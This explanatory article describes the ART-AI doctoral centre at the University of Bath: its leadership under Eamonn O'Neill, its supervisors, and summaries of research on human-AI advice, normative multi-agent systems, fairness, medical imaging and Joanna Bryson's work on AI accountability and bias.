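# Who leads ART-AI at the University of Bath: its director, its supervisors and the role of Joanna Bryson

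## What ART-AI is and who directs it

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI (ART-AI) is a PhD programme at the University of Bath. It trains graduates from computer science, engineering, the social sciences and policy to research artificial intelligence with its uses and consequences in mind. Eamonn O'Neill, a professor of computer science at Bath, has directed the centre since it launched in 2019. Its main funder is UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that brings together Britain's research councils. One of those councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), manages the training grant on UKRI's behalf.

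A Centre for Doctoral Training (CDT) admits PhD students in yearly cohorts, who take courses and meet partners together as well as doing their own research. On the older British route, a student joins a supervisor and works more or less alone on one project. EPSRC reserves CDTs for fields where researchers need both breadth and depth, according to UKRI's *EPSRC Centres for Doctoral Training exercise 2023*, and every centre must also teach responsible research and innovation.

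The money comes as one large grant covering several years of students. Under the conditions in UKRI's *Centres for Doctoral Training*, the grant goes to the lead university, which must agree terms with any partners. The conditions also give duties to the principal investigator, the academic who answers to the funder for the grant. For instance, they must make every reasonable effort to attend when the research councils call the centres together, and must ask for an extension if a part-time student will run past the grant's end date. Co-investigators, the other colleagues named on the grant, share the work, but the funder deals mainly with the principal investigator.

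UKRI also monitors the centre fairly closely. It appoints a project officer who sits on the centre's management or steering group and receives the minutes. It can ask for progress reports, visit, or open a formal review near the midpoint of the grant, and after a review it can require an action plan or adjust the funding. The conditions for the AI centres require at least 50 four-year studentships, which cover fees, a living allowance and project costs. The grant pays for only some of these, and the university and its partners must guarantee the rest. Fees and living allowances for at least ten students must come from outside UKRI.

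### Founding and degree

The University of Bath (2019) announced ART-AI on 21 February 2019 as one of 16 new AI centres at 14 universities. UKRI put £100 million into the centres, the universities added £23 million, and partner organisations promised £78 million in cash or in kind. The centres planned to train 1,000 PhD students. When ART-AI published its first annual report, O'Neill put Bath's award at £6.9 million, which is a little above the average of £6.25 million per centre. ART-AI's *Economic and Societal Impact* page lists the grant's reference number as EP/S023437/1.

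The centre formally began in April 2019, and its first cohort arrived that September. Bath aimed for at least 60 students, ten more than UKRI required. It also assembled a consortium of more than 30 partners, including Rolls-Royce, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Church of England.

Recruitment started within days. NYU ITP's *Funded PhDs at New Center for Accountable, Responsible, and Transparent AI* (2019), dated 26 February, described the degree as a one-year Master's in Research (MRes) followed by three years of doctoral work. Under UKRI's conditions for this structure, students who meet the centre's requirements in the master's year move on to the doctorate automatically. In March, the Association for Logic Programming's *PhD positions in Bath (UK)* (2019) advertised at least ten fully funded places a year for five years. Students would design research projects with the partners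 and do placements in other research environments.

Bath wanted to produce "specialists with perspectives", which ART-AI explains as people with expert knowledge of their main discipline who also know about the wider issues that the use of AI raises. O'Neill said in 2019 that AI specialists would deepen their technical skills and learn about applications and ethics, engineers would learn what AI can do and what it requires, and social scientists and policy experts would learn enough about AI to assess it and advise governments, regulators and firms.

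ART-AI's research is broader than its name suggests. Its publications on accountability and transparency include a method for explaining the behaviour of reinforcement-learning systems (programs that learn by trial and reward) and a study of AI governance under the second Trump administration. Others cover sonar surveys of munitions on the seabed, machine learning for chemical reactions and the decoding of nerve signals. Much of the centre's output is applied AI, or science that uses AI, by researchers whose training included ethics and policy.

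### The director

O'Neill was head of Bath's Department of Computer Science when the university announced ART-AI, and the announcement also introduced him as the centre's director. UKRI, which funds the centre, lists it as "Led by Professor Eamonn O'Neill" on its *How we work in artificial intelligence* page, last updated in April 2024. UKRI gives only one name for each of the 16 centres, so the list doesn't rule out a deputy or co-director.

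Better evidence on that point is ART-AI's *Our Staff* page, which gives a title for every member of the management team. As of August 2026 O'Neill was "Centre Director & Academic Supervisor". Nobody else had the title of centre director, or of co-director. (Marina De Vos is director of training, which is a different job.)

As director, O'Neill wrote the opening remarks in all six ART-AI annual reports from 2019–20 to 2024–25. In the 2020–21 report he welcomed a third cohort of 18 students, the largest up to then, from more than 250 applications. In 2021–22 he reported that six of the first cohort's nine students had been on placement despite the pandemic. In 2022–23 he looked ahead to the last of the five UKRI-funded cohorts, and the following year he reported the first thesis submissions. His 2024–25 remarks began with the graduates and their careers in industry and universities.

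ART-AI has since published a report for 2025–26, available on its *News & Insights* page. The staff list of August 2026, from the end of that academic year, still showed O'Neill in the post. The centre's news in December 2026 included no announcement of a successor.

The director of ART-AI is not automatically head of the department, although O'Neill held both posts in 2019. When the second cohort arrived in autumn 2020, ART-AI listed talks by Mike Fraser as head of Computer Science and by O'Neill as centre director. O'Neill is now head of department again, according to his current staff biography. He also holds the academic rank of full professor. At universities that use the older British titles, the rank just below is Reader, listed on the staff page as equivalent to an American associate professor.

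At Bath, an independent advisory board also oversees the director. Its job is to monitor the centre's performance and offer advice. Husna Siddiqi, an information-protection specialist at KPMG, chairs the board, and its members come from organisations including the Cabinet Office, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the engineering association IEEE.

### O'Neill's research

O'Neill works on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use technology and how to design it to suit them better. He aims to develop an applied science of the subject, with design principles based on theory and tested with real users, according to the *Eamonn O'Neill* page of SAMBa, another doctoral centre at Bath. Much of his earlier work was with industry. He held two fellowships with Vodafone's research arm, which led to patents on interactive mobile services, and he led large projects such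 as Cityware, which joined Bath, Imperial College London and University College London with companies including Nokia and Hewlett-Packard. He has written well over 100 papers, according to Techritory's *Eamonn O'Neill* profile.

His publications through ART-AI are mostly about either virtual reality or how people respond to AI. The virtual reality papers include one from 2021 on how emotion and a sense of control affect the feeling of being present in a virtual place. Those on responses to AI include a 2025 paper on healthcare robots and a 2024 paper, written with Huixin Zhong and Janina Hoffmann, that applies behavioural economics to the European Union's ban on certain AI practices.

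A recent experiment in the second group illustrates the method. In *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026) asked whether people conform to AI advisers as they do to other people. Their co-authors included O'Neill and Hoffmann, who is also an ART-AI supervisor. Psychologists distinguish informational influence, where people follow others because others may know something, from normative influence, where they follow to fit in or win approval. The two are hard to separate in ordinary life. For example, a junior doctor who defers to a consultant may do so for both reasons.

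The researchers recruited 60 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded anyone with a background in computer science. Each participant played an assistant physician deciding whether a patient had appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis, an inflammation of the bowel. In each of 52 scenarios, they saw one symptom and the diagnoses of one to three earlier clinicians, some human and some AI, then chose a disease and rated their confidence. They earned small bonuses for correct answers and for well-judged confidence.

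Every clue was right two times in three, whether it was a symptom, a human's diagnosis or an AI's. Each clue therefore doubles the odds of the disease it points to. If the clues balance, the probability is 50 per cent; one extra clue on one side makes it 67 per cent, two make it 80 and three make it 89. A participant who cared only about being right would count the clues and ignore the labels. The researchers took any extra weight on the human label as their measure of normative influence.

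Participants followed the evidence, choosing the likelier disease 90 per cent of the time at the 89 per cent level. The researchers found no sign that a higher share of AI advisers weakened the link between evidence and confidence. A further test found the two kinds of adviser equivalent in this respect, but only because the researchers had doubled their original threshold for a meaningful difference to allow for the small sample. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the data rule out a large difference between human and AI advisers, but not a small or medium one.

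Whether advisers were labelled human or AI still made a difference. When advisers supported the symptom that participants had seen for themselves, participants followed it 84 per cent of the time if the advisers were labelled human and 78 per cent if they were labelled AI. The gap was widest when the evidence as a whole was evenly balanced (69 against 57 per cent), and it disappeared when the evidence was strongest.

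To put a size on the effect, the researchers fitted a model in which each kind of clue has its own weight:

log odds of appendicitis = bias + *b*₁ × symptom + *b*₂ × human advice + *b*₃ × AI advice

Each clue enters the calculation as plus or minus the logarithm of 2, and Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, gives each a weight of 1. Participants gave human advice a weight of 1.00, AI advice 0.87 and their own symptom 1.41. Each clue was right 67 per cent of the time, but participants treated the AI clinician as if it were right about 65 per cent of the time and their own symptom as if it were right about 73 per cent of the time. They did prefer human advice to AI advice, but only modestly, and much less than they preferred their own information to anybody's advice.

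"Normative" may not be the right word for that preference. The advisers were fictitious, and nobody was there to approve or disapprove. Participants may have doubted that the AI was as accurate as they were told, a possibility that Zhong and colleagues raise. In a second study, they gave the advisers different levels of accuracy, and the preference for humans disappeared. Participants instead gave too little weight to advice in general, perhaps because they now had to consider both accuracy figures and head counts.

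The paper grew out of a doctorate that Hoffmann and O'Neill supervised and EPSRC sponsored. *Understanding Social Influence on Decision-Making in Human-AI Teams* (Zhong, 2024) also reported two experiments on authority. Presenting an adviser as having formal authority made no significant difference to people's decisions. Letting the adviser decide whether to punish them made their decisions worse, to a similar degree whether the adviser was a human or an AI.

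### What O'Neill says the centre is for

In the University of Bath's 2019 announcement of ART-AI, O'Neill argued that ethics had become essential because machines could increasingly "inform, augment and even replace human decision-making". He wanted the centre to give "a national and global lead on AI ethics", and expected students from different backgrounds to work in teams on real problems and reflect on what they were doing.

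His later statements are shorter and put more emphasis on whether people can understand the systems. In the 2023–24 report he placed an "ethical and responsible approach to creating accessible and intelligible AI" at the core of the centre, and hoped the first graduates would carry it into their careers. A year later he wrote of an "ethos of responsible and explainable AI" that students spread through placements, research visits and outreach. He has also mentioned the diversity of the students several times, and in 2022–23 he said he was proud that the centre had maintained it over all five years of entry. These remarks come from the centre's own publications, so they are better evidence of O'Neill's aims for ART-AI than of how far it has achieved them.

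## How the management team and the supervisors divide the work

O'Neill runs ART-AI with eight colleagues. De Vos is in charge of the training programme, Brent Kiernan manages the office, and six theme leads each look after one area of the centre's work. ART-AI listed these posts in August 2026:

| Name | Post | Discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Marina De Vos | Director of training | Computer science (logic-based AI) |
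| Brent Kiernan | Centre manager | University administration |
| Julian Padget | Theme lead, innovations in AI technologies | Computer science (multi-agent systems) |
| Özgür Şimşek | Theme lead, machine learning | Computer science (machine learning) |
| Emma Carmel | Theme lead, AI and public policy | Sociology and politics |
| Charles Larkin | Theme lead, impact of AI on the economy and society | Economics and public policy |
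| Alan Hunter | Theme lead, partnerships and international relations | Engineering (underwater sonar) |
| Ben Metcalfe | Theme lead, autonomous systems and robotics | Biomedical engineering |

Carmel and Larkin represent the social sciences in the leadership. Carmel studies how states use algorithms to govern and how they govern migration. Larkin is director of research at Bath's Institute for Policy Research and spent most of the 2010s advising members of the Irish parliament. Of the other four theme leads, two are computer scientists and two are engineers.

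Hunter's theme is the centre's outside relationships rather than a field of research. He grew up in New Zealand and worked on naval sonar in the Netherlands and at a NATO research centre in Italy before moving to Bath. Kiernan has been at ART-AI since it was founded. He previously worked at other doctoral centres, including one in digital entertainment that he managed at Bath. He is the only member of the team who doesn't supervise students.

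Padget is a theme lead, not a co-director. Şimşek directs a different centre at Bath with a similar name, the *Centre for Artificial Intelligence*, and Padget and De Vos are among its academic members, according to the centre's page on the university website.

### Padget and De Vos on norms

Padget and De Vos were publishing together by 2006, well before ART-AI existed. Both study norms, which are explicit rules about what a person or program in a system may, must or must not do. Norms are useful where many independent programs deal with each other, as in an online market. The market's designer can't control how each trader's software makes decisions, but can set rules for all the programs and check whether they comply.

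In the tutorial *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, De Vos (2025) calls a set of norms of this kind an "institution". A stock exchange, a seminar and a self-service shop are all institutions in this sense. The theory borrows the philosopher John Searle's idea that an action in the physical world can count as something else under a set of rules. For instance, saying "aye" at an auction counts as an offer to buy at the current price.

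To write such rules down, the Bath researchers developed a formal language called InstAL. Owen Cliffe gave the first full account of it in his Bath doctoral thesis of 2007, and Padget, Elakehal and colleagues (2016), in *InstAL*, describe a later version. The designer lists the events that matter and the facts that can hold at any moment. Three kinds of fact do most of the work:

- **Permission.** An agent who acts without permission commits a violation.
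- **Power.** An action without power behind it has no effect under the rules.
- **Obligation.** This has three parts: what must happen, the deadline, and the violation that follows if the deadline comes first.

A person can have the power to do something without having permission to do it. If a company director signs a contract against the board's orders, the contract may still bind the company. A passer-by who signed the same contract would have no power to bind it.

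InstAL's software translates the rules into answer set programming, a way of stating rules so that a solver lists every outcome consistent with them. De Vos illustrates the translation with a sale:

sale(Seller, Buyer) **generates** intSale(Seller, Buyer) **if** hasGood(Seller), hasMoney(Buyer)

"Sale" is the event in the world, and "intSale" is the sale as the institution recognises it. In the translated version, intSale occurs at a given instant if, at that instant, the physical sale takes place, the seller has the goods, the buyer has the money, and the institution gives the sale power. If the buyer has no money, the institution does not recognise a sale.

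For a longer example, Padget and colleagues model the award of a building contract. An agent called Ting has the role of requester, and Alice and Bob are bidders. The opening runs as follows:

1. Ting publishes a request for tenders. Because Ting is the requester, this counts as a publication under the rules. Every bidder now has permission and power to register a bid.
2. Alice registers a bid. She acquires an obligation to submit it before the submission deadline, and the penalty for missing the deadline is a "late submission" violation.
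3. Alice submits the bid. That meets her obligation, and the count of bids received rises from zero to one. A new obligation appears, to notify Alice of receipt before another deadline.
4. Alice gets her notification. Bob then registers and submits a bid of his own, which takes the count to two and makes the building's tenders ready for review.

Later, the reviews come in, Alice's bid wins and Bob receives a rejection. Padget and colleagues wrote the publication, review, decision and notification phases as four separate institutions, with a "bridge" of further rules that carries events and facts between them, so Bob's submission in the publication phase can change a fact in the review phase.

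The same rules also apply when someone doesn't follow the expected steps. If the deadline had fallen between steps 2 and 3, Alice would have committed the late-submission violation. If she had tried to register before Ting published anything, she would have lacked both permission and power, so she would have committed a violation and her bid would not have been recorded. If Alice had published a request for tenders, it would have had no effect, because she isn't a requester.

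The researchers fixed the sequence above in advance. They can also leave the order open and have the solver generate every possible sequence up to a chosen length. A designer might check, for example, whether any sequence ends with a contract for a bid that nobody reviewed. If the solver finds none, this proves that no such contract can occur within that number of steps. InstAL can also run alongside a live system, updating the record after each event and notifying the agents of any new obligations.

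People and programs are often subject to several institutions at once, and the rules may conflict. Padget and colleagues distinguish two kinds of conflict. In a weak conflict, a fact is true in one institution and false in another. In a strong conflict, one institution obliges an agent to do something that another doesn't permit, as when a tax rule requires a firm to keep a record that a privacy rule forbids it to keep.

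Finding a conflict is easier than deciding how to fix it. De Vos and Padget co-authored *Normative Design using Inductive Learning* (Corapi, Russo and colleagues, 2011), which proposed a method for learning new rules and revising old ones from use cases that describe a situation and how the rules should treat it. In later work with Tingting Li, another Bath doctoral student, they gave the learning program sequences containing conflicts as examples of what the revised rules must exclude. The program then looked for a small change that would exclude them. If it finds several, a person still has to choose between them.

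The method has other limits, most of which Padget and colleagues discuss. A proof covers sequences only up to the chosen length, and in the worst case the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of events. InstAL has no clock, so a designer cannot write "within five days" and must define an event that marks the end of the fifth day. Writing the rules takes a good knowledge of logic, which excludes most of the lawyers and managers who might want to use InstAL. InstAL also registers violations without enforcing the rules, and leaves the response to the participants.

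I would add, from the nature of the method, that the proofs concern the rules as somebody wrote them.

If the designer leaves out an important event or writes an unfair rule, the solver cannot detect the mistake. However, the method does allow a designer to explain any violation by tracing it to a particular event and rule.

De Vos and Padget both have newer work in neighbouring areas. De Vos's tutorial includes the relation between norms and values as a topic beyond the basics, and in 2025 she co-authored *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* with Jack McKinlay, Janina Hoffmann and Andreas Theodorou. Value alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values. ART-AI lists the paper among its publications, and McKinlay and Hoffmann also worked on O'Neill's experiment on conformity. In summer 2025 Padget led a short EPSRC-funded project around a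 "CEN Working Group meeting" in Vienna, according to the University of Bath's *EPSRC* project page. CEN is probably the European Committee for Standardization, which uses those initials.

### The supervisors

Below the management team, ART-AI lists 50 supervisors. Fourteen are in computer science, ten in psychology, ten in engineering and six in the social sciences (politics, economics, education, social work and public policy). The other ten are three mathematicians, two chemists, two specialists in human movement, and one person each from management, pharmacology and genomics. These counts use each person's department or, for those based elsewhere, their field.

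Metcalfe appears on both the management and supervisor lists. The other seven academics in the management team also supervise, which brings the number of supervisors to 57. Of these, 18 are computer scientists, a little under a third.

Some supervisors study AI itself, and others work on problems that AI might help to solve. Matthew Grayson, a chemist, wants machine-learning models to replace animal tests of chemical safety. He argues that regulators and toxicologists will accept them only if they can see how the models make their predictions. Maria Battarra, from the School of Management, works on vehicle routing and humanitarian logistics. Hugh Lauder studies how technology changes the skills that people need for work.

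Several supervisors are based outside Bath. Ralph Hertwig directs the Center for Adaptive Rationality at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, where he studies how people make decisions with limited time and information. Şimşek shares this interest and worked at a Max Planck institute in Berlin before she joined Bath in 2017. Paulo Rocha is at the University of Coimbra in Portugal, and Araxi Urrutia is at the National Autonomous University of Mexico.

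The list is best read as a pool of people connected to the centre. It doesn't show how many students each person supervises, or whether they currently have any. Urrutia left her post at Bath in 2018, before ART-AI opened, but she co-wrote a 2023 review of brain ageing, included among ART-AI's publications, with the psychologist Michael Proulx and the evolutionary neuroscientist Alexandra de Sousa.

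### Two jointly supervised theses

Şimşek, Iulia Cioroianu (a political scientist) and Nick Pearce (a professor of public policy) supervised Damian Ziubroniewicz's doctoral thesis of October 2025, *Boosting Algorithms for Max-Min Fairness in Machine Learning*, according to the University of Bath. The project aimed to reduce discrimination in the output of machine-learning models while keeping the predictions as accurate as possible, according to ART-AI's *Damian Ziubroniewicz* page.

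Max-min fairness judges a model by its performance on the group it serves worst. If *L*(*h*, *g*) is the average error of model *h* on group *g*, the aim is to find

the *h* that minimises max over *g* of *L*(*h*, *g*)

Suppose a lender has 900 applicants from one group and 100 from another. Model A has an error rate of 10 per cent for the first group and 30 per cent for the second, or 12 per cent overall. Model B has error rates of 12 and 20 per cent, or 12.8 per cent overall. Ordinary training favours A because it makes fewer mistakes overall, while the max-min rule favours B. A requirement for equal error rates would favour a third model with a 25 per cent error rate for each group, even though B has lower error rates for both.

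Boosting builds a predictor out of many simple ones, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The designer can change which errors count most at each round, which makes boosting a natural place to intervene. *M²FGB*, a method from another team, combines the usual measure of error with a term for the worst-off group. ART-AI's profile of Ziubroniewicz gives the aim of his project but no results, so it doesn't show how much overall accuracy his own algorithms lost.

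Somebody has to choose the groups and decide which errors matter before the mathematics can start. Cioroianu, who works with survey experiments and large collections of text, could help judge whether the data describe those groups properly. Pearce once ran the prime minister's policy unit and served on Britain's Equalities Review. He could ask whether a public body could defend a model that makes slightly more mistakes about most people in order to make fewer about a minority.

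Joe Goodier's September 2025 thesis was on malaria microscopy. Larkin and Neill Campbell, a professor of visual computing, supervised him. According to ART-AI's *Joe Goodier* page, he was concerned that understaffed health services might adopt image classifiers too quickly. A classifier can score well in tests while relying on the wrong features of an image. He proposed instead to train a model on healthy images and measure how far a new image departed from them.

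Campbell had already done similar work in *Cell Anomaly Localisation using Structured Uncertainty Prediction Networks*, which he co-wrote with Vodenicharski, McDermott and colleagues (2022). They modelled the appearance of healthy cells to locate malaria parasites. This approach is attractive because the model doesn't need examples of every way a cell can look wrong.

Goodier first planned to use a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. He and Campbell then turned to diffusion models in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023). A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to its training images. It generally does this better for images like those it trained on, so larger errors can suggest that a new image is unusual.

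*Applying likelihood-based out-of-distribution detection to malaria microscopy using Deep Diffusion Models* (2024), which closely matches the thesis in title and subject, describes a version that also takes account of image classes. This type of classifier tries to remove the noise from an image under each possible label, then picks the label that gives the smallest error. The researchers reported that theirs was effective at picking out both poor-quality and diseased images in a set of stained microscope slides. They suggest that it could help clinics with few resources decide which patients need attention first, although a result on one set of images does not show that it would work in a clinic.

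Larkin, an economist with an interest in health policy, could contribute most to deciding how to use such a tool. A clinic has to choose how unusual an image must be before a technician looks at it. A lower threshold catches more infections but makes technicians check more healthy slides, so the best setting depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many technicians the clinic has.

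## Joanna Bryson's work on AI ethics at Bath

If a clinic sets that threshold badly, the people who built, bought and run the tool are responsible, not the software. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who worked at Bath until she moved to the Hertie School in Berlin in 2020, has defended this view for most of her career. Her argument starts from the fact that AI systems are artefacts. People decide to make them, choose their goals (if only by choosing how they will learn), and own them. She concludes that makers, owners and operators must answer for what a machine does, as they would for a car, and that nobody should build a machine that deserves to be treated as a person, because somebody would own it.

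### From artefacts to servants

Bryson first made the case before she came to Bath. In the mid-1990s she heard well-known scientists predict that machines would replace people, some with excitement and some with fear. In *Just Another Artifact* (1998), she and Phil Kime, then a colleague at the University of Edinburgh, tried to explain what both groups had got wrong.

They saw ethics as a mechanism that holds a society together, largely through empathy. People feel obliged to those they identify with, beginning with their families. But people also tend to treat language, mathematics and reasoning as the essence of being human, so they identify with machines that show these abilities and expect them to have other human traits, such as ambition. A chess program can beat most people without any representation of power or society. Humans have both intelligence and a desire for power because of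 how they evolved, but one doesn't automatically bring the other.

Bryson and Kime thought the danger of AI came from carelessness or malice in the people who control it, as with factories and weapons. Their example of responsible use was credit-card fraud detection, in which the program flags an unusual purchase and a member of staff phones the customer before anyone takes action.

Bryson and Kime also raised a difficulty for their own position. If people value culture as well as biological kinship, they might come to value a machine that carries their culture more than some human beings. Societies already make choices of this kind, they pointed out, when they send people to die for a religion or a political system. They didn't claim to have settled which choice is right. As a remedy for over-identification, they proposed giving people more direct experience of AI. They rewrote the paper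 for a leading AI conference in 2011 as *Just an artifact*, which still held that the promises and threats of AI are not different in kind from those of other artefacts.

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) applied the argument to robots in the home. In the 1990s she had worked on a humanoid robot that did not function at all, yet well-educated colleagues told her it would be unethical to unplug it. By "slaves" she meant "servants you own", which she distinguished from owning people. She claimed that servants are useful so long as nobody is dehumanised, that a robot can be a servant without being a person, that people may rightly own robots, and that it would be wrong to let anyone believe their robot is a person.

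The last claim rests on what people lose by using robots. People have limited time for relationships, so an hour spent keeping a robot company leaves less time for friends. Bryson allowed that a robot companion could sometimes do more good than harm, since isolated elderly people are healthier with a companion such as a dog. She worried more about institutions. When a train misses its stop at an unstaffed station at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. Automation has reduced the service from what a reasonable person could do to what the machine can do, and the company decides how much to spend on the machine.

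The chapter assigns most of the duties to robot builders. They should back up a robot's memory continuously, give it a mass-produced body and avoid making it capable of suffering. Then nobody would need to hesitate over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building.

### The Principles of Robotics

In September 2010 EPSRC, which now manages ART-AI's grant, and the Arts and Humanities Research Council held a retreat on robotics. According to Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, the funders feared that the British public might reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. Nobody had asked the participants to produce a document, but the academics wanted something to show for their time. The result went online in 2011, and a journal version followed from Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*. The five principles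 are, in brief:

1. Nobody should design robots as weapons, except for national security.
2. Humans are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including on privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and nobody should use the illusion of feelings or intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
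5. People should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot.

The first three principles correct Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which tell robots not to harm people, to obey orders and to protect themselves. The principles instead address the people who make and use robots. The exception for national security was a compromise. Bryson recalls that most of those present had pacifist leanings, but armies already used robots, and the group thought the document would lose its influence if everyone knew its first principle to be false.

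For the fifth principle, Boden and colleagues suggested a register like the one for cars. Someone whose wall a robot had damaged could look up its registered keeper and contact them first, even if the designer was later found to share the blame.

The principles have no legal force, although the British standard on robot ethics, BS 8611, incorporated them in 2016. Bryson, who helped write them, sees them as a forerunner of the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed in 2019. The two sets match more closely on transparency, safety and accountability than on weapons, which the OECD left out.

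Bryson thought that existing law should be adequate for ordinary manufactured robots. In *EPSRC principles of robotics*, Boddington (2016) was less sure. She argued that a product that is safe as designed can still cause harm where it is used, and that replacing human action with a robot's may change how people assign responsibility. Her argument still leaves responsibility with humans, but it suggests that deciding which human is responsible, and for how much, may be harder than establishing that a human is, and may need new rules.

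### Legal personhood and moral status

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", liable for the damage they cause. Bryson and two law professors, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant, replied later that year in *Of, For, and By the People*.

They accepted that the law could make AI systems legal persons. Legal personhood is a set of rights and duties, and legal systems have given versions of it to companies, idols and rivers. They therefore asked whether giving it to AI systems would serve any purpose, and they saw two ways it would do harm.

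One risk of giving robots legal personhood is that people could use them to avoid liability. Bryson and her co-authors cite the International Tin Council as a precedent. A group of states used the council to try to control the tin market. When the price collapsed in the 1980s, the council could not pay its debts, and the English courts would not make the member states pay them. A firm could similarly assign its riskiest work to a robot with its own legal identity and very little money. Bryson has since called an AI legal person "the ultimate shell company".

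Sanctions also might not work. A court can fine a company and, in some cases, jail its managers, so its staff have reason to obey the law. A robot might have no money left by the time of the judgment, and prison would not deter it. Bryson and her co-authors admitted that very careful planning might make robots accountable, but they thought the burden lay with those who wanted the change. In 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems should not have legal personality.

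Bryson took up the moral question in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018). A moral agent, in her definition, is something that a society holds responsible for its actions. A moral patient is something whose wellbeing a society considers itself responsible for. A baby is a patient but not yet an agent. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ethical systems and AI systems are both things that people make, so no scientific discovery can settle what status AI must have. Societies have to choose.
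2. A good choice should be coherent and should disturb existing norms as little as possible.
3. Making AI a moral agent would let its makers disown their decisions. Making it a moral patient would create a new competitor for care and resources, and perhaps a new victim.
4. Builders can avoid both outcomes by designing systems that do not suffer, seek status or face permanent loss.
5. They should therefore do so.

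Bryson has put the conclusion in one line: "We are obliged to make AI we are not ethically obliged to."

This argument has the advantage of not requiring a theory of consciousness. But the fourth step assumes that builders know which designs would suffer, and builders who are unsure what produces suffering can't be confident they have left it out. Bryson's evidence was that existing systems, such as chess programs, plainly did not suffer. If researchers showed that useful AI had to have human-like drives, she wanted them to stop and let society decide how much moral status to allow.

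David Gunkel, a philosopher who has known Bryson since they lived in the same Chicago apartment building in 1986, objects to using slavery as a framework at all. Its appeal is that Roman law treated a slave as partly a person and partly a thing, and machines seem to be neither. Gunkel argues that the model belongs to a particular culture, and that extending it to everyone else risks repeating the injustices of colonialism. A related worry, which goes back to Kant, is that people who get used to mistreating human-like things may treat each other worse.

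Bryson replies to the first objection that slavery was wrong because it dehumanised human beings, and a robot has no humanity to take away. On the second, she thinks people can be stopped from learning cruelty from how they treat machines either by treating the machines as human or by making it obvious that they aren't. She prefers the latter.

I think Gunkel is right about the metaphor, which brings in a history of domination that the argument doesn't need. The case for keeping responsibility with owners works just as well with the word "tool", and Bryson's papers of 2017 and 2018 make it without calling robots slaves. Her position is less helpful if somebody ignores her advice and builds a machine that merits moral concern. Bryson (2015), in *clones should not be slaves*, dealt with part of this problem by distinguishing robots from the modified humans of films such as *Blade Runner*. She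 has also said that owning a sufficiently human artefact would be unethical, which is a reason not to build one but doesn't settle what its owner should do once it exists.

### Testing transparency on a robot

The fourth principle says that a robot's machine nature should be transparent, and Bryson's group at Bath tested one way to achieve this. Robert Wortham and Andreas Theodorou were doctoral students in the group. (Theodorou later worked with De Vos on value alignment.)

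Their robot, R5, was a small wheeled machine that explored a room looking for people. It chose what to do from a plan its programmers had written, with priorities such as avoiding obstacles, detecting a human and exploring. A program called ABOD3 displayed the plan as a diagram and highlighted the priorities active at each moment. If R5 suddenly reversed, an observer could see from the diagram that it was avoiding an obstacle.

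Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson first tried this online with 45 people. Twenty-two watched a video of the robot alone, and 23 watched a video that also included the display. The researchers then asked what the robot was doing and why, and scored the answers for accuracy:

| Measure | Robot only (22 people) | Robot and display (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of explanation, from 0 to 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 |
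| Said the robot was "thinking" | 36% | 65% |
| Rated intelligence, from 1 to 5 | 2.64 | 2.74 |

*Improving Robot Transparency* (2017) reported two experiments. In the first, the display improved the accuracy score by about 80 per cent, although the group that saw it got only a little over half marks. In the second, visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the robot directly, and the display again improved their understanding.

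Bryson and Kime had hoped that experience of real AI would make people identify with it less. But in the online study, people who could see the AI's workings understood it better and were also more likely to say that it was thinking. The groups were small, and the result may be harmless, since a program that chooses between priorities does think in a limited sense. However, in a 2024 pilot study with the humanoid robot Pepper, Bryson and colleagues in Germany also found preliminary signs that users attributed more agency to the robot when it displayed its goals, according to Bryson's summary.

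In 2019 the Bath researchers put the display on mobile phones, so that a user could point the camera at a compatible robot and see the robot's current goal. The method suits robots whose programmers have written down a plan. A large neural network has no such list of priorities to show, so researchers who want to explain today's language models have had to look for other methods.

### Human biases in word embeddings

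Bryson's most prominent experimental work from these years is about the human biases that machines learn from language. She wrote *Semantics Derived Automatically From Language Corpora Contain Human Biases* with Aylin Caliskan and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, and *Science* published it in April 2017.

A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a direction in space. A program learns the numbers from a large body of text, and words that appear in similar contexts point in similar directions. "Cat" is close to "dog" because people write similar things about both. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two words, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

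The researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words. People generally pair flowers with pleasant words faster than they pair insects with them. The Word Embedding Association Test replaces reaction times with cosines. It takes two sets of target words, *X* and *Y* (say, flowers and insects), and two sets of attribute words, *A* and *B* (pleasant and unpleasant). Each target word *w* gets a score:

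*s*(*w*) = average cosine of *w* with the words in *A* − average cosine of *w* with the words in *B*

A positive score means that the word is closer to the pleasant set. The effect size compares the two groups of targets:

*d* = (average *s* in *X* − average *s* in *Y*) ÷ standard deviation of *s* across *X* and *Y* together

Suppose flowers score 0.06 on average, insects score −0.03, and the standard deviation of all the scores is 0.06. The difference is 0.09, so *d* is 1.5. With two groups of equal size, *d* can't exceed 2.

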